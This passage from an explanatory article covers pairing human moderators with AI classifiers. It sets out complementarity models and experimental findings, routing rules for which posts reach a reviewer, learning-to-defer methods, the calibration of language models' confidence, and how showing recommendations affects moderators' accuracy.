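Suppose τ_H = 1 and β = 1 as before, but the moderator already has 90% of the AI's cues. If the AI alone is right 59% of the time, the pair is right 75.4% of the time, slightly less than the moderator alone at 76%. If the AI improves to 65%, the pair drops to 75.1%. The improved AI supplies more cues, but the moderator already has nearly all of them, so double-counting them hurts accuracy more than the few new cues help. As the AI improves further, the new information starts to outweigh the double-counting, and the pair's accuracy rises again.

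This effect is small, less than one percentage point here, and occurs only when the AI is much weaker than the person. A larger problem arises when a platform chooses between two classifiers. Suppose one is right 81% of the time and shares no evidence with the moderator, while the other is right 84% of the time but its evidence includes all of the moderator's. By the formula, the pair is right 87% of the time with the weaker classifier and 83% with the stronger one. A platform that compared only the classifiers' own accuracy would choose the one that makes the pair less accurate.

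In the model, some undertrust can also be useful. With 90% overlap and an AI that is right 67% of the time, a moderator who takes the advice at face value is right 75.2% of the time. A moderator who gives it a fifth of that weight is right 76.1% of the time, because this reduces the double-counting of shared evidence. But undertrust lowers accuracy when the AI is good and its evidence is new. In the first row of the table, a moderator who cut the AI's weight to a quarter would lower the pair's accuracy from 89% to 84%, no better than the AI alone. Telling moderators to be sceptical can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the classifier.

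Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* In their model, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or makes the effort to work out the answer themselves. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and working out the answer always gets it right but deducts half a point for the effort. A rational person then accepts recommendations when the AI is at least 75% confident and solves the other cases themselves. Improving the AI on cases where it is 60% confident doesn't help the pair, because the person would have solved those cases anyway. It can be worth making the AI less accurate on those cases to get more recommendations that are safe to accept.

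This worked on an artificial dataset built for the study. Training a simple classifier to maximize the pair's expected payoff instead of its own accuracy lowered its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the average payoff from 0.59 to 0.65. On four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, the actual payoff fell. The training had rewarded an expected payoff calculated from the classifier's own confidence, which predicted the actual payoff poorly. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the four datasets found classifiers with slightly better payoffs on only two. The people in these experiments were also simulated. So the most accurate classifier isn't necessarily the best one to pair with a person, but giving up accuracy is unlikely to gain much on real data.

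### What experiments have found

The broadest test of complementarity is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pools the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

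Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). So even if a company correctly reports that its moderators improved after getting a classifier, the classifier might have done better alone.

The results differed by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs were less accurate than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, pairs did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but that average came from only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance. Moderation is a choice from fixed options, so it falls in the group where pairs did worse.

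Who was better to begin with made an even larger difference. The pair beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, participants sorted pictures of birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On birds, people alone scored 81% and pairs 90%. On hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and pairs 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Some of the difference may simply be because a stronger AI is harder for the pair to beat.

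Results vary widely around these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that pairs were improving. But the loss reappeared when the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

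Only 171 of those effect sizes came from experiments that tested the AI alone, and leaving out the outliers shrinks the loss to −0.20. The researchers' own checks on the agents were also small. Still, in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, pairs usually did worse than the better partner alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test rather than a finding.

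Kong and colleagues checked their model against ChatBench, a dataset in which workers answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. Across 2,199 answers, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Pairs using GPT-4o scored 85%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88%, which puts these pairs in the automation region. Pairs using Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, scored 79.5%, while Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show which was more accurate.

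The data support the division into regions better than they support double-counting. The estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and workers did not ignore it completely. The pairs with GPT-4o lost mainly because workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The impairment region did not appear in the data. Overlap was highest in maths and close to zero in moral reasoning, which might be good news for moderation, though answering multiple-choice ethics questions is very different from judging slurs in comment threads.

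A pair can be more accurate than either alone even when the AI is clearly stronger than people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and groups of people voting together were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the web evidence the AI had gathered, accuracy rose to 91.3%, which is almost 30% fewer errors than the AI made alone.

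That success depended on the AI's confidence being a good indicator of when it was wrong, and only part of it lasted. After more practice, the individual accuracy of people working without the AI rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the AI's evidence no longer helped them. In Kong and colleagues' terms, the overlap may have grown, because practised checkers could find the evidence themselves.

Advice can also make people's judgements less independent. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Among people who saw a short list of Sonnet's possible answers, that fell to 20.6%, while overall accuracy barely changed. A platform that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

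Fewer experiments test moderation itself, and they tend to omit the comparison with either the person alone or the machine alone. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people recruited online to judge whether chatbot conversations were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation based on one demographic group's ratings, and the correct answer was the majority view of a larger, more varied pool. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with only the recommendation and 48.2% of the time when they also saw a direct prediction from a stronger model. A third form of help, which pointed out features of the conversation that the recommendation tended to miss, raised accuracy to 60.9%.

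This fits the idea that new evidence helps more than another verdict. But the participants weren't moderators, and even with the best help they were wrong on almost four conversations in ten. The experiment compared kinds of help, so it doesn't show that the pair was more accurate than the stronger model. Meta's tests didn't include the pair.

### What a moderator may know that the classifier doesn't

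If moderators know a lot that the classifier doesn't, moderation should resemble the bird pictures more than the hotel reviews. Some of that knowledge is cultural. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, showed translated Korean comments to two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany. Both thought a comment about rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators" was offensive. Korean readers did not, because the phrase refers to people who helped Japan's colonial government, whom Koreans widely condemn. The students also didn't understand a comment joking that a television comedy show was bound to fail. The joke was that real events had become more absurd than the show.

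The researchers then built a system in which GPT-4o looked up background for each comment and three copies of the model voted on it. If the copies disagreed, three students from outside Korea decided by majority vote. The system was right on 78% of 171 comments, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. Much of the gain came from the background notes, since accuracy rose from 72% to 78% on the 143 comments decided without the students. On the 28 disputed comments, the students' majority was right 75% of the time and the individual copies between 43% and 61%. With so few disputed comments the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that people can improve accuracy even when they don't know the culture, if they are given the context.

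Moderators also know their own community. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions on 24 Reddit forums over five years. About one in seven belonged to a case in which moderators, human or automated, contradicted each other. These disputes were especially common over trolling and brigading (people from elsewhere descending on a forum together). A single comment is rarely enough to identify either, but a moderator may recognise the username, remember an earlier argument or notice that several new accounts have arrived at once.

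When a bot acted first in a dispute and a person made the final decision, the person had usually restored a comment the bot had removed. But the logs end in November 2022, when many of these bots were simple word filters, and a current model would avoid some of their mistakes. The researchers also counted the final decision as correct, so a person who reversed a bot was right by definition. They found that language models' judgments matched the final decision less often in disputed cases than in undisputed ones.

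Large language models have narrowed the gap with human moderators most where the knowledge a model lacks can be written down. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes earlier work in which commercial models from the GPT-4 era matched human moderators at applying a forum's written rules. It also describes a system that used GPT-4 to detect new hate terms on Twitter and scored between 90% and 99% on a measure that combines precision and recall. New slang is therefore a weaker reason to use human moderators than when updating a classifier meant collecting thousands of new examples.

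*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects that AI can only draw on the past, whereas moderators have to work out what a community's values mean in new situations. This is a good objection to a model given only the rules, but a weaker one if the model can look up moderators' recent decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) tested a system that retrieves similar past cases and uses their outcomes as votes on the new one. On three Reddit forums, its precision was 87% to 90% and its recall 90% to 92%, while a model given a few examples had 65% to 71% precision and similar recall. Such a system still needs people to decide the earlier cases, and it has no close precedent for a new kind of post.

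Unwritten norms have been harder to convey to models. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which comments a Reddit forum's members had voted up. Given a description of the forum, the comment being replied to, and two replies, the best prompted model picked the more popular reply about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Small classifiers trained on each forum's own data reached 74%. The prompted models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, are no longer current, and popularity isn't the same as following the rules. The study also didn't test moderators, who might have found the task hard too. Still, the result suggests that classifiers can learn some of a forum's local knowledge through training even when nobody can put it into a prompt.

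Giving a model more context may also make its judgements more like a person's. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) showed pairs of invented posts to 1,854 people and six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each had to pick the post that more clearly broke a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning more often mentioned the replies and the number of likes, so models can use the surrounding context.

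The task had no right answers, so Davidson could compare people's and models' effort but not their mistakes. If people and models also go wrong on the same difficult posts, a moderator will help least with the posts the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

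## Which posts should go to a person?

If people and classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same posts, the choice of which posts people check matters a great deal. Moderators on a large platform see only a tiny share of posts. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when the platform had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. At that ratio, the main design choice is the routing rule, which picks the few posts a moderator will see.

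### Three routing rules

The simplest rule sends moderators the posts with the highest scores. If the classifier would otherwise remove those posts, this rule catches false positives. It misses false negatives, such as a threat in local slang that scores 0.1, and moderators may spend much of their time confirming obvious violations. The rule works well for making a shortlist. In Waterschoot's test at NUjij, software recommended the highest-scoring comments under each article, and moderators found some worth featuring under all but one of the articles they assessed.

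A second rule sends reviewers the posts the classifier is least certain about. If *p* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a post is a violation, the review score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The rule catches both false positives and false negatives if the classifier was unsure, but it misses confident mistakes. If the classifier had given the Argentine poem a very high score, for example, the rule would have missed the error.

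The third rule sends a person the posts where an error would do the most harm. Suppose leaving up a violation does 5 units of harm and removing a permitted post does 1. If *p* is well calibrated, the expected harm is 5*p* from leaving a post up and 1 − *p* from removing it. A classifier acting alone should choose the action with the lower expected harm, so it should remove every post with *p* above 1/6. The expected harm of letting it decide is then the smaller of the two numbers. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) gives this as min(*C*fn × *p*, *C*fp × (1 − *p*)), where *C*fn and *C*fp are the harms of a false negative and a false positive.

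| Estimated probability of a violation (*p*) | Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) | Expected cost if the classifier decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

A moderator with time to review only one of these five posts would get the first under the highest-score rule, the third under the uncertainty rule and the fourth under the harm rule. The classifier would leave the fourth post up, despite a 15% chance that it is a violation.

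A platform can also treat mistakes on some posts as more serious than mistakes on others, since a death threat is worse than an insult and a post with a million views can do more damage than one with ten. But somebody has to decide how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed threat, because data can't determine that number. The rule also misses posts whose harm the platform has underestimated.

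All three rules send moderators the posts where the most would be lost if nobody looked, but they differ in what they assume happens to a post nobody looks at. If posts stay up until a moderator removes them, the only possible loss is a missed violation, so moderators should see the highest-scoring posts first. This was the case in the simulation of Twitter, where software ranked tweets for moderators. If the classifier acts by itself at a threshold of 0.5 and both kinds of error are equally bad, the expected loss is greatest at *p* = 0.5, which gives the second rule. If the classifier acts by itself and one kind of error is worse, the third rule follows. So a platform that starts letting its classifier remove posts should probably also change the order in which moderators see them.

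### How much review improves accuracy

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced two measures for comparing routing rules. Review efficiency (RE) is the share of reviewed posts that the model would have got wrong. Combined accuracy is the share of all posts that end up with the right verdict after the moderator has corrected some of the model's mistakes. If α is the review capacity, the share of posts that moderators can look at, then:

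combined accuracy = Acc + α × RE

Here Acc is the model's own accuracy. Review corrects the verdicts the model got wrong and leaves the rest unchanged. The share of all posts that are both reviewed and misclassified by the model is α × RE.

Suppose a model is right on 92% of 10,000 posts, so it gets 800 wrong. Moderators can review 5%, or 500 posts, and RE is 40%, so the model got 200 of those 500 wrong. Correcting them fixes a quarter of the model's errors and raises accuracy to 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94, or 94%. If the platform had picked the 500 posts at random, the model would have been wrong on about 40 of them, and accuracy would have risen to only 92.4%.

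### When the moderator can be wrong too

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification but don't relax it, although doing so takes only a line of algebra.

Suppose the reviewer is right with probability *h*, whether or not the model is. Before review, the model had 1 − RE of the reviewed posts right. After review, a share *h* of them are right. The gain in accuracy across all posts is therefore:

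α × (RE − (1 − *h*))

If *h* = 0.85, the moderators in the example fix 170 of the 200 mistakes they see but reverse 45 of the 300 correct verdicts. The net gain is 125 posts, which brings combined accuracy to 93.25%, compared with 94% if the moderators made no errors. If RE is only 5%, they see 25 mistakes and 475 correct verdicts. They fix about 21 of the mistakes and reverse about 71 of the correct verdicts, so accuracy falls to 91.5%, which is lower than it would be without human review.

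| How the platform picks the 500 posts | RE | Accuracy if reviewers are always right | Accuracy if reviewers are right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good routing rule | 40% | 94.00% | 93.25% |
| At random | 8% | 92.40% | 91.65% |
| Poor routing rule | 5% | 92.25% | 91.50% |

The model alone is 92% accurate, so only the good routing rule beats it in the last column. Review helps only where the person errs less often than the model, that is, where RE is greater than 1 − *h*. A moderator who is less accurate than the model overall can still raise accuracy, but only on posts where the model does badly.

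Comparing the classifier's chance of error with the reviewer's gives a rough way to set the two thresholds between which posts go to a person. If the classifier is well calibrated and its own cut-off is 0.5, its chance of being wrong on a post scored *p* is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time therefore improves on it only for scores between 0.15 and 0.85. For a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, the range narrows to 0.3 to 0.7.

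The assumption that *h* is the same for every post is weak, because posts near 0.5 are often hard for people too, just as people in Shi and colleagues' study did badly on the questions that Sonnet got wrong. The formula still holds if *h* is the reviewer's average accuracy on the posts that the rule sends, but this could be far below their accuracy on ordinary work. Suppose moderators are right on 90% of all posts but on only 55% of those in the queue. With an RE of 40%, review would then lower accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. To measure moderators' accuracy on the queue, a platform would need several experts to recheck a sample of the posts they reviewed.

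### An early benchmark

Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and its sister unit Jigsaw tested the first two rules on data meant to resemble a real deployment. They trained versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, then applied the trained models to a million comments from about 50 English-language news sites, where the topics and slang were different.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the plain version of the model, AUROC fell from about 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news sites.

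Accuracy rose from 92% to 96% over the same move from Wikipedia to news comments, but the rise is misleading. Only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, compared with almost 10% on Wikipedia, so a program that approved every news comment would have been about 97.5% accurate. Combined accuracy has the same weakness because it builds on plain accuracy and counts every error equally, so Kivlichan and colleagues prefer a version of their measure based on AUROC.

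Sending moderators the posts the classifier was least certain about usually worked better than sending them the highest-scoring posts. The reported gains were more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency and about 0.01 in the combined AUROC of the model and simulated moderator. On the Wikipedia comments, switching to the uncertainty rule helped more than any of the tested changes to the model, at every review capacity from 0.1% to 20%.

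The uncertainty rule lost its advantage in review efficiency when moderators could review more posts. On the news comments, with standard training, the highest-score rule became more efficient than the uncertainty rule at a capacity of about 2%. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest this is because false alarms were more common than missed violations. A long enough list of the highest scores will include most of the false alarms, while the uncertainty rule will by then be selecting posts that the classifier probably got right. For platforms where only a moderator can remove a post, they suggest trying a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain posts.

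These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and the moderator was simulated and never made a mistake. The measures are still useful because they apply to any model that can rank posts for review.

### When the queue fills up

According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically use two fixed thresholds and send moderators the posts whose expected harm falls between them. These borderline posts are the best use of a moderator's time if harm varies equally around the average for every kind of post, because they are then the most likely to have been misjudged. But harm varies far more for some kinds of post than for others, so the borderline posts are not always the best ones to review.

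Suppose nine in ten links to an obscure video site lead to something harmless and the tenth leads to graphic violence. On a scale where positive scores mean harm and negative scores mean value, each harmless link scores −2 and each violent one scores 8. The average is −1, so the classifier leaves the links up, and the violent ones cause an expected harm of 0.8 per link. Now suppose half of all mildly rude replies score 0.2 and the other half score −0.3. Their average of −0.05 is much closer to the borderline of zero, but leaving them up causes an expected harm of only 0.1 per reply. A rule that sends moderators the posts with averages closest to zero would pick the rude replies, even though checking the links would prevent eight times as much harm per post.

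Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to how busy moderators are. During a contested election, thousands of posts may fall between the thresholds, and many will be reviewed only after most of their readers have seen them. On a quiet morning, moderators may run out of posts to review while the classifier's mistakes outside that range go uncorrected.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm adjusts to the queue instead. For each new post, it estimates the harm that the better automatic action would do over the time people will go on viewing the post. It sends the post to a reviewer only if that harm outweighs the extra delay, which it judges by the number of similar posts already waiting. When a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks a post from the kind with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that kind takes to review. It can also send posts purely to collect labels, because the classifier learns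 only from posts that someone has reviewed.

They prove that, in the worst case, relying only on the classifier or only on people causes an average loss that grows in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. With their algorithm, the loss grows only with the square root of that time. In simulations, the algorithm also did much better than rules that ignore the queue. But the proof assumes that reviewers have limited time yet always see a post's true harm. That may not hold when a moderator rushes because the queue is long.

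### Training the classifier around the moderator

All the rules so far assume that the moderator is equally accurate on every kind of post. Suppose a classifier is right on 65% of posts in a regional dialect and 80% of posts that quote slurs, while a moderator who doesn't speak the dialect is right on 60% and 95%, respectively. An uncertainty rule would wrongly send the dialect posts first. Reviewing 100 of them would add five errors, while reviewing 100 posts that quote slurs would remove fifteen.

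In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed a method for this problem called learning to defer. The developer trains a model that can either decide a case or pass it to a particular person. For each case, the system's loss is the model's loss if the model decides and the person's loss if the model passes the case on. Training minimizes the total loss, so the model learns to pass on the cases where that person is likely to do better.

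An older method, rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty each time the model abstains. Madras and colleagues show that it is a special case of their method. If the person's loss is the same on every case, for example because they are never wrong, it acts like a fixed penalty. Routing by the model's uncertainty alone therefore makes sense if the moderator is equally reliable on all posts. The more a moderator's accuracy varies between kinds of post, the more there is to gain from taking it into account.

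Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. The model should defer when the probability that the person is right is at least as high as the probability that the model's best guess is right. To train a model to do this, they add an extra output called "defer" alongside the ordinary labels, so that the probabilities of all the outputs add up to 1. The loss on each training post is:

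−log *q*(correct label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log *q*(defer)

Here *q* is the probability the model assigns to each output. If the person got the post wrong, only the first term remains, and training pushes the model towards the correct label. If the person got it right, the model can lower its loss by raising the probability of either the correct label or "defer". Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss gives the best rule.

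A small model can't learn everything, so it also benefits from concentrating on the posts that the person gets wrong and leaving the rest to them. When Mozannar and Sontag trained image classifiers on only 2,000 examples, their method was right on 70% of the images. A simpler method was right on 62%. It trained one model to classify images and another to predict whether the person would be right, then compared the two.

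On social media posts, the difference was much smaller. The experiment used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A simulated reviewer was given the correct label for 75% of the tweets in African American English and 90% of the others, and guessed the rest. The classifier alone was about 89.5% accurate. The classifier and reviewer together reached 92.9% with learning to defer and 92.4% with the simpler method.

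Routing also affected whose tweets were wrongly flagged. The classifier wrongly flagged permitted tweets in African American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other permitted tweets. When Mozannar and Sontag paired it with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap for the whole system rose to 45 points under the simpler method. With a different reviewer, who was less accurate on tweets not in African American English, the gap fell to 15 points. Learning to defer did not produce a significantly smaller gap than the simpler method. So a platform can't assume that adding fair reviewers to a biased classifier will make moderation fairer, and needs to measure the false positive rate for each group after routing.

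The training data is hard to get in practice. The developer needs posts with both a reliable correct answer and the moderator's own verdict, and enough of them to reveal where the moderator is weak. Moderators change jobs and learn new slang, so that record goes out of date. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, reasoning that people tend to share some weaknesses. That could work for mistakes that most moderators make, but it wouldn't show which moderators speak the dialect. Both teams relied on simulated decision-makers, so their results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with real moderators.

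### Marking in advance where the classifier may act

Moderators can also do the routing themselves. In conditional delegation, people mark in advance where they trust the classifier, and it acts only there. Lai and colleagues tested a version in which people did this with keywords. If a moderator chooses "idiot", the software reports comments that contain the word and that the classifier labels toxic. A purely manual rule, like those moderators write for Reddit's AutoModerator, would report every comment containing the word.

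Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers and excluded six for failing a basic check. Each participant searched a collection of comments and wrote at least ten keyword rules. Three quarters of them could see the classifier's predictions and wrote rules for delegation, while the others wrote manual rules. Half of the participants worked on new comments from Wikipedia, the source of the classifier's training data, and half on comments from Reddit, which it had not been trained on.

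On the Wikipedia comments, delegation was more precise than either the classifier alone or manual rules. Even "you", a word too common for a manual rule, worked well as a keyword because the classifier was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

On the Reddit comments, delegation was again more precise than the classifier alone, but it was no better than manual rules. The classifier was weak, with a precision of only 0.58 even when it reported only comments scoring 0.93 or higher. Several slurs were such reliable signs of toxicity that a manual rule could report every comment containing them. The method therefore helped least on unfamiliar material, where moderators have the most reason to limit what a classifier does.

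The participants weren't moderators, and people who know a forum well might have chosen better words. The experiment mainly measured precision and the number of toxic comments reported. Nothing happened to comments that matched no rule, so a forum could get very precise reports this way and still miss most of its abuse. But the method has a practical advantage over learning to defer, because moderators can read the rules and delete one that isn't working.

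### Can a platform route by a language model's confidence?

Most of these rules need a probability. A small trained classifier produces one automatically, but a prompted large language model may return only a verdict. A platform can prompt the model to include a confidence estimate, or it can use the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, if the provider makes them available.

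In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues tested both on models from the GPT-4o period. Most of the team work at Zefr, a company that screens online content for advertisers. They trained a small additional model to predict whether a language model's verdict was right. Its inputs included the answer probabilities, the stated confidence and whether the language model had marked the case as inconclusive because evidence was missing or the policy didn't cover it.

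In one test, GPT-4o-mini gave about 900 verdicts on English texts and got 150 wrong. The best rule based on answer probabilities alone sent 331 verdicts to a person, while the additional model sent 148. The published costs imply that each caught about 100 of the errors. Review efficiency, Kivlichan and colleagues' term for the share of reviewed verdicts that were wrong, was therefore about 31% for the rule and about 68% for the additional model.

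Bachar and colleagues calculate that errors would cost $127 without review, and that the total would be $132 with routing by answer probabilities and $38 with their method. But their formula counts the benefit of review twice, because it charges for every missed error and also subtracts the value of every caught one. Counting each missed error and each review once gives about $127 without review, $219 with routing by answer probabilities, and $123 with their method. They priced a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so even if reviewers never make mistakes, at least 64% of the posts they see must contain errors for review to pay for itself. Their method barely exceeds that threshold, at 68%, while routing by answer probabilities costs much more than no review. Both methods would do better if reviewers were cheaper or errors cost more.

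Stated confidence was poorly calibrated by itself, but leaving it out of the additional model raised costs by roughly 5–15% on the researchers' measure. Asking the language models to reason step by step made matters worse, because they became more confident but no better calibrated. On a second dataset, of short videos in 12 languages, the additional model helped with some language models and made little or no difference with others.

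More recent models may be better calibrated. Yadav asked 14 of them, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3, for the probability that a comment was toxic. The average gap between the stated probabilities and people's judgements ranged from about 5 percentage points for the best OpenAI models to 19 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. A gap of 5 points would be good enough for most routing, but the test used only 56 comments, so the ranking of the models could easily change in a larger one.

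The reliability of a model's confidence also depends on what the platform wants to find. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its own errors. Confidence seems to be a worse guide to which posts people disagree on. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to identify the quarter of 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset on which human annotators disagreed most. A single model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Asking the same question ten times and counting how often the answers matched gave 0.64.

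Their own method reached 0.72. They prompted GPT-5.4 Nano to judge each post from five perspectives, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression and following the law, and to give reasons. Software then compared the verdicts and the reasons. The most promising posts for human review were those where the reasons were similar but the verdicts differed, which may mean that the choice depends on which value takes priority. The method takes five model calls per post, and it predicts disagreement between people rather than errors by the model.

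Yadav's main experiment shows how much those two aims can differ. It used a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, at $0.000025 a comment, on 142,658 comments from news sites. For each comment, the dataset records what share of people called it toxic. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.46 for finding the comments that divided people most, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.75 when Yadav asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measured how undecided the answers were. The same method scored only 0.52 on a hate speech dataset from another platform.

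But the model's confidence was useful for reducing the total penalty from errors and reviews. Yadav assigned a penalty of 5 to a missed violation, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review. Perfect knowledge of people's judgements would have improved on random routing, and routing by confidence achieved about a third of that improvement. Sending moderators the comments that divided people was no better than random routing. If half of all people call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as a review, so asking a moderator doesn't reduce the total. A platform might still want a person to decide such cases because they involve a judgement about values, but the benefit would be legitimacy, and the platform shouldn't expect fewer errors.

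The confidence rule worked partly by luck. The model exaggerated toxicity so much that when it gave a probability of 0.5, only about 24% of people agreed that the comment was toxic. At those costs, leaving a comment up and removing it are equally risky when its probability of being toxic is 17%, so the comments that looked most uncertain were close to those where the expected cost of a mistake was highest. When Yadav corrected the probabilities and again sent moderators the comments closest to 0.5, the results were slightly worse than random. Using the corrected probabilities to rank comments by expected cost, as in the third routing rule, restored the original performance. A platform that recalibrates its model without changing its routing rule could therefore make its queue worse.

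## What should the moderator be shown?

When a post reaches a moderator, the platform has to decide what to show alongside it. The first moderator of the Argentine poem saw one image, and the review tool could have added a score of 0.97, a recommendation to remove it, a box around each slur, a paragraph defending the recommendation, or arguments both for removing the image and for leaving it up. Unlike a box, which shows the moderator where to look, a recommendation suggests what to conclude, and experiments indicate that this can do a lot of damage when the classifier is wrong.

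### Context

Showing the moderator the other seven images would have fixed the poem's review screen without any AI. But when a post comes from an unfamiliar culture, the missing context may not appear anywhere in the post or the thread. Park and colleagues, whose system had GPT-4o write background notes on Korean comments, tested the notes separately on 12 comments. The notes explained references and slang but gave no verdict. Three students from outside Korea, who could also answer "I don't know", were right 22% of the time without the notes and 61% with them.

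The gain would probably be much smaller on an ordinary moderation queue, because the researchers picked comments that depend heavily on Korean culture and the students judged the same 12 comments twice. The notes also raised GPT-4o's accuracy, from 67% to 92%. The students judged these comments much more accurately with the notes, but still less accurately than the model.

### Scores and recommended verdicts

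Seeing the classifier's score could help moderators decide when to rely on it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this on a different task, in which 72 people guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own guess, then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right on similar cases, such as "8 times out of 10".

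People who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. So people understood the number and acted on it, but their final answers were no more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so falling back on their own judgement didn't help. In a follow-up with nine people, a chart of how each fact had affected the AI's prediction changed neither their reliance on the AI nor their accuracy.

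How useful a score is to moderators also depends on how the platform chooses which posts to send them. If it sends the posts scored closest to 0.5, nearly every post they see has about the same score, so the score does little to help them tell posts apart. A score is more informative in a queue with a wider mix of scores, such as one made up of user reports.

Showing moderators a recommended verdict is riskier than showing them only evidence. Jain and colleagues gave ten groups of fact-checkers different versions of their AI's output, focusing on the sentences where the AI was least confident. Fact-checkers who saw its label, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, following its advice when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. As the fact-checkers gained practice, the displays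 that pushed them towards an answer began to lower their accuracy.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, in which crowdworkers' answers moved towards the labels a language model suggested. It leaves open whether people with specialist knowledge, or a connection to the community concerned, would resist the suggestions better.

Showing people two possible answers instead of one may be safer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance but shows no sign of harm. In Shi and colleagues' study, however, a short list of Sonnet's possible answers made people worse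 at catching its mistakes.

### Highlighted words

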